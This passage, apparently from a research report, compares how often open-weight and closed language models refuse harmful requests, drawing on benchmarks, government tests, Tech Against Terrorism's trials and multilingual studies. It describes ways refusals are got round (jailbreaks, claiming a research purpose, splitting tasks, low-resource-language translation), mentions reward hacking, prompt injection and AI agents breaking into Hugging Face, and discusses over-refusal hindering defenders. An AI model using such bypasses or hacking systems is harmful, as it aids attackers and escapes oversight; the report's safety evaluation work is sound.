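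The index combines five tests, four of them adapted from the public tests FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench. Artificial Analysis wrote the fifth to see whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. It restricted the index to harms that are almost universally condemned and have no legitimate use, and left out subjects such as bias, manipulation and privacy, where the correct response depends on judgement or context. Nous Research, one of the companies that supported Artificial Analysis's wider list of risks, accepts that models should decline a small core of requests, as its RefusalBench scoring also suggests.

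The final score is an average of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the compliance rate on harmless ones, with refusals weighted more heavily. This stops a model from winning by refusing everything, but it can hide how often a model complies with harmful requests. If refusals counted double, for example, a model that refused 60% of harmful requests and answered every harmless one would score 73, as would a model that refused 80% and answered only 60% of the harmless ones. The two might be equally good for a business choosing an assistant, but the first would comply with an attacker twice as often. The refusal rates, not the composite score, are therefore the figures to use when looking for ready substitutes.

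FORTRESS scores models separately on risk and on over-refusal, which is the refusal of harmless requests. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, built it from more than 1,010 prompts written by experts. They cover weapons of mass destruction and explosives, political violence and terrorism, and criminal and financial activity. Each harmful prompt has a harmless counterpart. Graders use a separate rubric for each request, so the score is closer to a measure of real help than a general "safe or unsafe" label is. Scale AI's *Fortress* leaderboard ranks models by their average risk score and shows the over-refusal score beside it. The prompts are adversarial, however. Knight, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) designed *FORTRESS* to test how robust safeguards are, because they thought existing benchmarks often failed to do so. A high risk score may therefore come from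 a model that would refuse the same request made plainly.

This difference between plain requests and attacks explains many of the apparent contradictions in published figures. For example, *Security Stress Test*, by the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open-weight model, blocked 100% of direct harmful requests but complied under a simple attack that people can reuse without changing it. On plain requests, the model is at the opposite extreme from a minimally safety-trained release, but an attacker would not need to tamper with it or find a substitute. Tamper-resistant refusals would not help, because the attack does not change the weights.

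CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's earlier models measured compliance with malicious requests under a common jailbreak, so it belongs with the attack tests. Its compliance rates are not comparable with R1-0528's RefusalBench score, which came from plain requests.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, also measures resistance to jailbreaks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* had 78 model reports by December 2026, and its tests of chemical and biological misuse each covered 54 models. The score is the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. Google DeepMind's closed Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, scored 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological ones, and OpenAI's closed GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4% for chemical weapons. These rates are low, but repeated attempts raise the chance of success, as calculated earlier, so for these closed models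 the hosting company's ability to spot someone who keeps trying matters a good deal.

*New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026), a short article on the news site iAfrica, reported that open-weight models fared worst on the tracker. The figures behind that claim concern reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task, and prompt injection, in which text planted in a web page or document hijacks the agent. Both are real safety problems, but a model that cheats on a coding task may still refuse to help a user make a weapon, so these figures provide almost no evidence about refusal.

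### Requests that look like technical work

Some comparisons find little difference between open and closed models. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, a LessWrong post, reports generally similar safety scores, with open-weight models scoring notably lower only on biological risks. Ubicloud found that open models matched its frontier baseline on standard tests, including StrongREJECT and HarmBench. As a cloud company, Ubicloud is not a neutral judge of open models, but its result agrees with the LessWrong post and with the May 2026 audit, in which Llama, Falcon and Qwen complied with few harmful requests.

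Results from technical tasks are very different. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber and dual-use biology tasks it was given by SaferAI, a nonprofit. Dual-use tasks draw on knowledge that has both legitimate and harmful uses. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, reported that CAISI and the UK's AISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards allow it to help with agentic exploit development. In this work, the model plans and carries out the steps of an attack with software tools.

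Both sets of results can be true. StrongREJECT and HarmBench consist largely of openly harmful requests, and developers have trained their models on many requests like these. A technical task might instead involve writing a working exploit for vulnerable software supplied in the prompt, with no mention of a victim, and ordinary safety training is unlikely to make a model refuse that.

A refusal rate of zero on such tasks is harder to interpret, because not every dual-use biology question deserves a refusal, and a model that answers all of them is not necessarily complying with harmful requests. SaferAI's result does show that GLM-5.2 did not withhold answers based on who was asking or why, which may be enough for an attacker. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 may be wording-dependent models, at least on cyber tasks, but confirming this would take the paired test described earlier.

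A single average also hides differences between topics. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025), which used a tool called Aymara AI, found that scores differed significantly across both models and topics. Nearly all the figures here come from English prompts, and refusal rates can differ in other languages.

### The figures side by side

The table groups results for open-weight models by type of test and includes the previous section's results on Mistral, DeepSeek and Hermes models.

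| Model | Kind of test | Result | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 3 7B | Toxic and harmless prompts from OR-Bench | 0.00% harmful compliance, 9.47% over-refusal | Al Hasan and Biswas |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Same | 0.16% harmful compliance, 0.80% over-refusal | Al Hasan and Biswas |
| Llama 3 8B | Same | 0.30% harmful compliance, 11.12% over-refusal | Al Hasan and Biswas |
| Airavata 7B | Same | 11.70% harmful compliance, 40.70% over-refusal | Al Hasan and Biswas |
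| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Same | 29.71% harmful compliance, 0.26% over-refusal | Al Hasan and Biswas |
| Mistral chat model | 20 harmful prompts | Complied with 19 | Messenger |
| Mistral 8B, December 2025 | Plainly harmful prompts from a set of 30 | Refused 77% | *Hannibal Mistral* |
| Mistral models, March and May 2026 | Same | Refused 93–97% | *Hannibal Mistral* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Direct harmful requests | Refused 100% | *Security Stress Test* |
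| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | RefusalBench (higher means fewer refusals) | 16.7 | Teknium and colleagues |
| Qwen3 14B, reasoning on | Same | 42.2 | Teknium and colleagues |
| Hermes 4 14B, reasoning on | Same | 74.3 | Teknium and colleagues |
| GLM-5.2 | Offensive-cyber and dual-use biology tasks | Refused none | SaferAI, reported by The Next Web |
| Kimi K3 | Agentic exploit development | Safeguards allow it | AISI and CAISI, reported by NIST |

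The five OR-Bench results are comparable with each other because they used the same prompts, grader and settings. The three RefusalBench scores are also comparable with each other, though reasoning may affect models differently. The two *Hannibal Mistral* rows are comparable too, but they rest on so few prompts that one different answer changes a rate by several points.

Results from these groups are not comparable. Qwen 2.5 7B's 0.16% is the share of unsafe answers to toxic prompts, while Qwen3 14B's 42.2 is a score for not refusing requests that leading models typically decline, so the two figures do not show that safety collapsed from one generation to the next. Qwen3 may have answered many of those requests harmlessly or badly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 100% and DeepSeek-R1-7B's 29.71% come from different prompts and graders, and the models have little in common beyond the company's name. GLM-5.2's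 result does not show how it would respond to a blunt request for a phishing email, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's does not show how it would respond to neutral-sounding exploit work.

Published grades need similar care. The industry group MLCommons warns that grades from its safety test, *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, carry substantial uncertainty because of the choice of prompts, errors by the grading models and variation in a model's answers to the same prompt. The test uses artificial prompts and includes no sustained conversations. Single-prompt tests don't measure what happens when a real attacker gets a half-useful answer and asks a follow-up question.

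### Whether the spread has narrowed since 2023

The share of plainly harmful requests that open models refuse ranges from almost none to all. In the OR-Bench results, models of about the same size gave unsafe answers to between 0% and nearly 30% of toxic prompts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct request in one test, while the Mistral chat model complied with 19 of 20 in another.

There is less evidence on change over time. The Llama series changed little between 2023 and 2024, since Llama 2 already gave almost no unsafe answers on ToxiGen. Qwen improved slightly from a good starting point. Mistral changed most, almost certainly for the better, but the size of the change is uncertain because the figures for its early and recent models come from different tests. Models from the large developers seem to have converged on refusing blunt requests. Stanford AIMS Lab lists the HELM version of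 HarmBench as saturated, which presumably means that many models now score too high for it to distinguish them well.

Safety grades are a poor way to track how often a model family refuses harmful requests over time. MLCommons grades each model against a reference drawn from the accessible models of the day, so a model whose behaviour stayed the same could get a worse grade because its competitors improved, or a better one if the whole field became more permissive.

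The most compliant open model available today is at least as compliant as the most compliant one of 2023, because nobody can withdraw the models released then, and Hermes 4 has since added another option. Large developers' models now refuse more often, so fewer capable models comply with blunt requests, which gives some protection against careless or impulsive misuse. For a determined attacker, the more important gap in refusals is now in neutral-sounding technical tasks. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, both far more capable than anything Mistral released in 2023, help with these tasks without much resistance.

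## Which hazards light safety training covers

A model can refuse nearly every harmful request on one subject and help freely with another, so whether it counts as unsafeguarded depends on the hazard. Someone with a particular harm in mind can choose, from the models able to do the task, the one that gives usable help with the largest share of harmful requests in that domain, and can choose a different model for a different harm.

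Two models can have the same overall refusal rate but refuse different subjects. If one refuses every weapons request and no fraud requests, and another does the reverse, both refuse 50% of a test with equal numbers of each, yet someone with both models could get help with either subject. The second premise of the argument from substitutes is that models comply on the subjects that matter, and the evidence for it is much stronger for some hazards than for others.

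### GLM-5.2 on hacking and biology

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is the most careful evidence on a single open model. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers with no filter added, as a private user would. It used a compressed version of the weights because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own customers. To check that neither the compression nor a setup mistake had damaged the model, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on a science test and a mathematics test. All of its tests used GLM-5.2 with its trained refusals intact.

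CAISI ran two quite different tests for hacking. The first used 30 single-message requests for help with tasks such as planning attacks, writing exploits, sabotage and evading security software. Every request stated a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, since much of the same work is legitimate when a security team does it. GLM-5.2 refused most of them. CAISI then tried 30 public jailbreaks on each model and kept whichever worked best, but GLM-5.2 still complied with only a low percentage of requests. The jailbreaks also tended to make its answers less detailed. On this test, GLM-5.2 appears to have fairly solid safety training.

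The second test used ten tasks from ExploitBench, a public benchmark built from recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. CAISI counted how many messages, up to 300, each model completed before a refusal or a filter stopped the work, and GLM-5.2 never refused.

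CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2's safeguards do not fully prevent it from helping with cyber attacks when the request isn't framed as openly malicious. That is probably right, but one test uses single questions and the other uses long sessions with software tools, so the difference in format may explain part of the gap. Ten tasks is also a small sample, since a model that refuses a quarter of such tasks would still refuse none of ten about 6% of the time. Even so, GLM-5.2 clearly refuses far less in the long sessions than on the single questions, and Kimi K3 also helps with exploit development despite its safeguards.

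GLM-5.2 answered CAISI's sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, but less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI graded whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, not whether the answers were correct, so the result shows that GLM-5.2 was willing to answer but not necessarily that its answers were useful.

CAISI tested the American models with the classifiers and other system-level safeguards that ordinary customers face, but tested GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 with none. Some of the American refusals may therefore have come from filters, so the result does not show that Z.ai trained its model to refuse biology questions less than Anthropic or OpenAI did. The comparison among the three Chinese models is cleaner because none of them had these safeguards.

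SaferAI's tests of GLM-5.2 agree with CAISI's on hacking. The model refused none of SaferAI's offensive-cyber tasks. Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's closed model, refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the same benchmark on it, according to The Next Web. SaferAI put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind Opus 4.7 in capability on cyber and biology tasks. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI summed this up as "The frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk". A slightly weaker model that complies is more useful to an attacker than a stronger one that refuses.

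SaferAI saw no refusals on biology, while CAISI saw at least some, probably because they asked different questions. SaferAI used dual-use tasks, many of which a legitimate scientist might set, whereas CAISI selected queries for their sensitivity. GLM-5.2 may therefore refuse only the more alarming biology requests. CAISI's result deserves more weight because CAISI published its methods, while this report has SaferAI's findings only from news coverage.

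### Requests a terrorist might make

Tech Against Terrorism, a London nonprofit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, has tested many more models on a wider range of subjects. Its *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) reports a July pilot with 27 models and almost 2,500 prompts covering 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse on the organisation's list. Each prompt was a single question in English, with no follow-up and no jailbreak. Most of the models were open-weight, and two were stripped models included as a worst case.

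The models fully refused 57% of the prompts. Another 15% of answers opened with a refusal or a warning and then supplied the content, which Tech Against Terrorism calls hedged compliance. Grading only the opening sentences would have put the refusal rate at 72%. About a third of all responses gave usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. Refusal rates for individual models ranged from almost 90% to below 50%, according to The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026).

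The differences between subjects were just as large. The models refused about 80% of requests on explosives, but only about a third of those on edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons or obtaining firearms. They complied with roughly two-thirds of requests on operational security (how to keep a plot hidden), planning with AI agents and autonomous operations.

These figures pool all the models, including the two stripped ones, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If the prompts were spread evenly, leaving those two out would raise the refusal rate on explosives from 80% to about 86% and lower compliance on operational security and planning from two-thirds to about 64%, so the contrast between subjects would remain. Figures for one model on one subject would be much less reliable, since 2,500 prompts over 27 models and 26 kinds of misuse comes to three or four answers per combination.

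Tech Against Terrorism also found that compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the stated purpose of a request changed from causing harm to research and the technical content stayed the same. This is close to the paired test needed to identify a wording-dependent model, but the results are pooled over models, so they show that the behaviour is common without identifying which models have it.

In October, Tech Against Terrorism repeated the exercise on 134 models. It wrote more than 200 requests in three versions each, for a total of 627. One version came from a declared terrorist, one was framed as a covert operation and one came from a self-described safety researcher, according to ENTER.CO's *IA y terrorismo*. Declared terrorists got a usable response just under 2% of the time and self-described researchers 16.9% of the time, according to The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give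 advice for terrorist attacks* (2026). Those averages can't include the stripped models, because thirteen of them, complying as the pilot's two did, would alone have raised the declared terrorist's success rate above 8%.

The October rates are far lower than the pilot's, but this isn't good evidence that models improved in three months, because the requests, the models and the scoring all changed. The stated purpose affected the rates in both runs, by a factor of nearly nine in October and two and a half in the pilot.

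In the October results, only two of the 134 models passed, both provisionally. Eighty-one failed outright, and the other 51 gave some useful advice. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, a model failed if it fully answered even one request on a mass-casualty subject, or if it scored under 90 on a 100-point scale that gives refusals more weight on graver subjects. This rule is strict enough that a model with a one-in-200 chance of fully answering each mass-casualty request would fail a test with 200 such requests about 63% of the time.

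That strictness suits a developer deciding whether a model is safe to publish. It is less helpful for identifying substitutes for tampering, because an attacker needs a model that helps reliably with a particular task, and a model that complied once in several hundred requests may refuse everything the attacker wants. The National's headline figure is therefore a poor guide to how many open models could replace a tampered one. The 16.9% average is more informative, but the most compliant models matter more to an attacker. In the pilot, apart from the two stripped models, these were the two Mistral models tested.

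#### Open and closed models

Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, which is open, ranked safest in the pilot, with the Chinese developer MiniMax close behind, so openness did not separate the safer models from the less safe ones. Falcon3 had also given no unsafe answers on OR-Bench in the May 2026 audit, and its 7-billion-weight version scored 99 out of 100 in October.

CBS News reports that open and closed models scored similarly in the October run, while ENTER.CO, drawing on WIRED's reporting, says the closed models did better on average. Both could be true if the gap was small. Either way, the finding is about how models answer a question, not whether a host can then close the user's account.

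#### Open models on guns and antisemitism

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that combats antisemitism, tested 17 open-weight models in September 2025 and found similar unevenness. According to Jewish Insider's *ADL study finds leading AI models generate extremist content after antisemitic prompts* (2025), the models produced dangerous content 68% of the time when asked about untraceable guns and silencers, and gave specific details 44% of the time when asked for the addresses of a city's synagogues and the nearest gun shops. They produced Holocaust denial in only about 14% of cases. None refused a question built on the old claim that Jews control global finance, but a model can answer that question by rebutting the claim, so answering it is not necessarily a failure.

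#### What tamper resistance would preserve

A safeguard that survives tampering preserves a model's existing refusals but does not fill the gaps between them. If a developer made the typical model in the July pilot perfectly tamper-resistant, the model would still refuse to help with explosives about 80% of the time, and users could not remove those refusals, which would be a real obstacle. But it would also still help with planning or with avoiding the police about two-thirds of the time, without any tampering.

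A defender of tamper resistance can argue, with some merit, that the covered subjects are the ones where refusals do the most good, because advice on knives or on staying hidden is easier to find elsewhere than working instructions for a bomb and adds less to an attacker's chances. But Tech Against Terrorism counted help as usable only if it went beyond what an easy web search would find, and about a third of the pilot's responses met that standard. The argument also doesn't hold for exploit development, where the potential damage is high and GLM-5.2 did not refuse at all.

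### Why coverage is uneven

#### Developers train for the questions they expect

Models learn to refuse from examples, and someone has to think of each kind of example. Explosives are an obvious topic to include. Questions about hiding a plot's finances or organising its members are less obvious, and a model has to generalise to them from examples about other things. This fits the evidence above that models refuse requests about explosives far more than requests about edged weapons. It also fits Kim and Kim's finding that training on stock refusals makes models react to alarming words, since "explosive" is a more alarming word than "knife".

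Governments and companies also concentrate on a few hazards. Tech Against Terrorism says that governments' pre-release reviews of models focus mainly on cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear risks, with terrorism secondary. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, examined the safety documents that companies publish with their models. OpenAI's document for GPT-5.5 lists extremism as a category of disallowed content, and Anthropic's documents for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 mention it as a scenario in adversarial testing, but neither company defines the term. Google's document for Gemini 3.5 Flash has no similar language.

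Graham Webster of Stanford notes in The Next Web's article that China's AI rules are aimed more at political content and social stability than at catastrophic cyber or biological misuse. Companies that must satisfy those rules will work on political questions first. This may partly explain why Z.ai's model lets through more biology requests than its American rivals do, though the missing filters could also account for some of the difference.

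The ADL's result on guns is good evidence that expectations matter separately from wording. The ADL asked models how to buy a gun when legally barred from owning one. That request hardly sounded innocent, yet the models produced dangerous content 68% of the time. A model that had learned to look for bad intentions in general should have refused.

#### Legitimate and malicious requests can look identical

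Expectations cannot explain the result on exploits, because everyone in the industry expects requests for exploits. The difficulty there is that a security tester and a criminal may type the same words. The model sees only the text $x$ of a request, and the most it can infer about the sender is

$$P(\text{attacker} \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid \text{attacker})\,P(\text{attacker})}{P(x \mid \text{attacker})\,P(\text{attacker}) + P(x \mid \text{other})\,P(\text{other})}.$$

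Suppose 1% of the people who ask for exploits are attackers. If they word their requests as everyone else does, the two probabilities of $x$ are equal and the chance that a sender is an attacker stays at 1%. Refusing would then turn away 99 legitimate users for each attacker. If a request states a criminal purpose, and attackers are 1,000 times as likely as others to state one, the chance rises to about 91% and refusing makes sense. CAISI's ExploitBench tasks resemble the first case, and its 30 malicious requests resemble the second. GLM-5.2's behaviour is therefore roughly what a developer would get by training a model to refuse only when the text of a request provides good reason to.

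Attackers can choose how they describe their purpose, so a refusal that depends on a declared harmful purpose stops only people who declare one. These may include some impulsive or careless people, but not a competent criminal. Anyone can claim to be a researcher, and a model cannot check, so the claim should hardly change how it responds. In Tech Against Terrorism's tests, the claim changed the response a great deal. Adam Hadley, the organisation's founder, said that a model which answers the supposed researcher and refuses the declared terrorist has been made "polite" rather than safe.

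Refusing more widely also has drawbacks. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models, Hugging Face staff used GLM-5.2 to investigate because the guardrails on leading American models got in the way, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Yacine Jernite, who leads Hugging Face's work on machine learning and society, told CBS News that the closed models had mistaken the investigation for an attempted exploit. GLM-5.2's lower rate of refusal, which makes it useful to attackers, also made it useful to Hugging Face as the victim of an attack. SaferAI's trouble with Opus 4.7 shows that refusals can hinder testers too.

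Companies that host their models can partly distinguish defenders from attackers because they have information beyond the text of a request. They can verify that a customer works in security, relax the rules for that customer and monitor what happens. An open-weight developer has to build one set of rules into the weights for everyone, which AISI considers an especially serious limitation in dual-use domains such as cyber. In practice, the developer must choose between a model that frustrates defenders and one that assists attackers, and Z.ai seems to have chosen the second for exploit work. Z.ai released its next model, GLM-5.3, with an offer to scan open-source projects for bugs, and acknowledged that it would not control how people used the weights once they were public.

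#### Harmless-looking steps

Most refusal training pairs a single request with a single answer, so the model learns to judge a request as a whole. In agentic work, there may be no single request that reveals the harm. A model building an exploit compiles a program, reads an error message, changes a few lines and runs the program again, as ordinary programmers do every day. The steps are harmful because together they produce an exploit, and a model that judges each one separately will find little to refuse.

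Long tasks ought to favour the defender in one respect, because they offer many chances to refuse. If a model had a 1% chance of refusing at each message, independently, only about 5% of tasks would get through 300 messages without a refusal:

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05.$$

GLM-5.2's ten tasks without a refusal therefore suggest that its chance of refusing at any given step was very small, as one would expect if the individual steps looked harmless. A person running the weights privately could also resume from the point of refusal, so even a 1% chance per step would mostly just slow them down.

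Splitting a task also works without agents. The ADL's request for synagogue addresses and nearby gun shops is alarming because it combines the two. Someone could instead ask for the addresses in one conversation and the shops in another. Any map service would answer both requests, and refusal training could not reasonably stop either. Only a host that can see both conversations could connect them.

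More varied training examples should fix most of the gaps caused by unexpected questions, with fairly little effort. They would help less with dual-use work and split tasks, where the text often lacks the information the model needs to refuse correctly. To prevent harm there, a developer has to reduce what the model can do, as Moonshot did when it removed cyber material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and accept a less useful model.

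### Coverage by domain

The table shows typical coverage for each kind of request. The rows on terrorism pool many models, including some thoroughly trained to refuse, so a model with only light safety training probably refuses less often than the figures suggest. The rows on GLM-5.2 describe one model. Rates from different testers cannot be compared precisely, but differences in method are unlikely to explain why recognisable mass-casualty subjects rank near the top and neutral-sounding technical work at the bottom.

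| Domain | Typical coverage | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Holocaust denial | Good | 17 open models produced it in about 14% of cases (ADL, reported by Jewish Insider) |
| Explosives | Good | 27 models refused about 80% of requests (Tech Against Terrorism, July pilot) |
| Hacking, with a stated malicious purpose | Good | GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests (CAISI) |
| Sensitive biology | Partial | GLM-5.2 answered more often than American models and less often than other Chinese ones (CAISI) |
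| Locating targets and gun shops | Partial | 17 open models gave specific details in 44% of cases (ADL, reported by Jewish Insider) |
| Radicalisation and propaganda | Uneven | Some models that refuse on mass attacks help here (ENTER.CO, on the October run) |
| Edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons, getting firearms | Weak | 27 models refused about a third of requests (Tech Against Terrorism, July pilot) |
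| Untraceable guns | Weak | 17 open models gave dangerous content 68% of the time (ADL, reported by Jewish Insider) |
| Operational security, planning with agents | Weak | 27 models complied with about two-thirds of requests (same July pilot) |
| Dual-use biology tasks | None in GLM-5.2 | No refusals (SaferAI, reported by The Next Web) |
| Exploit development, no stated purpose | None in GLM-5.2 | No refusals on ten tasks (CAISI) |

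## Refusal in languages other than English

Nearly all the rates above come from English prompts. A model that refuses a request in English may answer the same request in Swahili or Latvian, so its safety training may protect only against misuse by English speakers. But its answer in Swahili may be worse, or not be in Swahili at all.

In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful requests into low-resource languages, meaning languages with little text online, and found that the translations could get past the refusals of GPT-4, a closed model. Dahir (2026) recounts in *SomaliBench Eval* that Deng and colleagues, who studied jailbreaks in several languages, also found harmful answers more likely in low-resource ones.

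### Why refusals carry over only partly

Training a model to refuse in one language usually affects its refusals in others, because it handles different languages with partly shared internal features. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) gave several open models extra safety training in 44 languages. Harmful answers fell almost as much in languages left out of the training as in those included.

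Most developers have much less varied material. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, cite a survey by Röttger and colleagues in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were only in English. They also trained Llama models to refuse, using examples in different mixes of twelve European languages. After training on 2,889 English examples, the 70-billion-weight model still gave harmful answers to 9.1% of harmful requests in the six lower-resource languages, compared with 1.2% in the six high-resource ones. After training on 34,668 examples spread evenly over all twelve, the rates were 0.8% and 0.2%.

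The second set was twelve times as large, so some of that improvement may come from the extra data. But training on 17,334 examples from the high-resource languages alone left the rate in lower-resource languages at 5.2%, so covering more languages probably matters too. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) similarly reports that training on high-resource languages alone consistently did worse than training that added others. The 8-billion-weight Llama was an exception, with a rate in the lower-resource languages of 3.3% after English-only training and 6.0% after the balanced mix.

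The model may also understand the request less well. Dahir found that four open models split text into 2.2 to 2.5 tokens per Somali word, against about 1.1 per English word. A model trained on little text in a language, and that splits its words into fragments, could fail to recognize a harmful request, or recognize it and still not refuse.

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tried to tell these apart. They scored each request by how closely the model's internal activity resembled its usual activity on harmful requests in high-resource languages. In most languages, a random harmful request outscored a random harmless one more than 85% of the time, even where the model seldom refused. So the model often had the information it needed. But harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower overall, and fewer reached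 the range associated with refusal.

A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model refuses when the score exceeds a threshold $\tau$, and scores for harmful requests follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Then

$$P(\text{refuse}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu - \tau}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $\mu$ fell by 1.3 standard deviations, refusals would fall from 88% to 44%, which is about the drop that Aziz and colleagues measured between high- and low-resource languages. This can't be the whole explanation, since in some cases the scores separated harmful from harmless requests poorly.

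Automated graders are a further problem, because developers use them to score answers in training and testers use them to measure the result. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, had a native speaker of each language rate 400 answers on a five-point harm scale. GPT-4o gave the same rating for 85% of the English answers, 81% of the Chinese and 78% of the Hindi. For Igbo and Swahili, they compared the grade of each original answer with the grades of two machine translations, and all three grades matched for only 60–86% of answers.

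Graders may also miss harms that depend on local rules. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8*, tested leading models as safety graders in 18 languages. On a standard test of spotting unsafe prompts, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL scored between 0.80 and 0.85 out of 1 in every language. On a test built from national AI rules, it averaged 0.53. All 18 languages have plenty of text online, so the steady scores on the standard test are weak evidence of how well it would do in languages with less, such as Somali or Igbo.

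### Measurements on open-weight families

Aziz and colleagues sent 572 harmful requests in each of 23 languages to three models from 2024. They grouped the languages as high-, medium- or low-resource by their share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of requests in the ten high-resource languages, 78.9% in the seven medium-resource ones, and 43.9% in the six low-resource ones (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba).

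The refusal rate of Qwen2.5 7B, from a family whose strongest languages are Chinese and English, fell from 85.6% in the high-resource language group to 28.8% in the low-resource one. Llama 3.1 8B's rate fell from 83.5% to 32.5%, and that of Google's Gemma 2 9B fell from 94.5% to 70.3%. The true rates may be somewhat lower, because the automatic grader was more likely to mistake an answer for a refusal than the reverse.

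Krasnodębska and colleagues measured harmful answers instead, with 1,400 requests per language. On average, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 2.0% of requests in English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese, and to 18.5% in Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian. Rates in the second group ranged from 2.3% in Polish, which Aziz and colleagues class as high-resource, to 34.6% in Latvian. The 70-billion-weight version had lower averages, at 1.6% for the first group and 4.4% for the second.

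Neuwinger and colleagues ran the broadest test, which covered newer models and 60 languages. They started from 200 harmful requests in English and made many translated and reworded versions of each. They also wrote harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones, to measure over-refusal.

| Model | Harmful compliance, original English | Harmful compliance, translated versions | Harmless lookalikes refused |
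|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |
| Apertus 8B | 8.5% | 10.1% | 10.2% |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 5.3% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.0% | 1.9% | 25.1% |

The gap between English and other languages is clearly no longer universal. Qwen3.5 27B gave almost no harmful answers in any language (1.2% in Zulu), and Llama 3.3 did worse in English than its average in other languages. Olmo, from the Allen Institute for AI, did give harmful answers in other languages, but an English-only test would have found it perfectly safe.

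Comparing Olmo's two figures somewhat overstates the effect of language, because the translated versions were also reworded. It is better to compare languages that went through the same rewording. Olmo complied with 2.4% of the French versions and 3.0% of the Chinese, but 24.4% of the Greek and 25.1% of the Bengali. Greek has a fair amount of text online, so the higher compliance is not limited to languages with the least text.

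The last column probably exaggerates over-refusal. When native or fluent speakers with safety expertise checked a sample, they agreed only 65% of the time that a lookalike was harmless.

Models built for languages other than English do not reliably close the gap between refusal in English and in other languages. Apertus comes from the Swiss AI Initiative, which also supported Neuwinger and colleagues' research. Its first version complied with harmful requests more often when they were translated than when they were in English. The newer version mostly fixed this but refused many more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Aya 23, which Cohere built for 23 languages, refused 83 of Dahir's 100 harmful requests in English but 5 in Somali, which is not one of those languages.

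Al Hasan and Biswas's May 2026 audit included several models built for particular markets, among them Airavata for Hindi, Jais for Arabic and Bllossom for Korean, but it used English test sets. Airavata's poor results are therefore for English requests, and it could behave better or worse in Hindi.

### When worse answers cancel weaker refusals

A refusal rate of 29% sounds like an open door, but many of the answers behind it may be useless. Let $r$ be the refusal rate in a language and $q$ the share of unrefused requests that get usable help. The share of all requests that get usable help is

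$$h = (1 - r)\,q.$$

Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests in English and gives usable help on 6 of the other 10. In a second language, it refuses only 40 of the same 100. If one in ten of the remaining 60 answers is usable, the attacker still gets help on 6 requests and gains nothing from the lower refusal rate. If three in ten are usable, the attacker gets help on 18 requests, three times as many as in English.

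The two effects cancel exactly when

$$\frac{q_2}{q_1} = \frac{1 - r_1}{1 - r_2},$$

which is one-sixth in this example. For the average rates that Aziz and colleagues measured, 87.9% and 43.9%, the break-even ratio is about 0.22. An unrefused answer in a low-resource language would have to be usable about a fifth as often as one in a high-resource language. That is a large drop, but some small models do worse.

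Dahir's Somali test shows this. He gave four models 100 harmful requests in English and Somali, and sorted the responses into refusals, substantive answers and unclear responses, which included gibberish and replies in the wrong language. He also asked 50 harmless questions in Somali and judged whether the answers were helpful.

| Model | English: refused / complied / unclear | Somali: refused / complied / unclear | Helpful on harmless Somali questions |
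|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 96 / 4 / 0 | 25 / 4 / 71 | 0% |
| Aya 23 8B | 83 / 17 / 0 | 5 / 4 / 91 | 2% |
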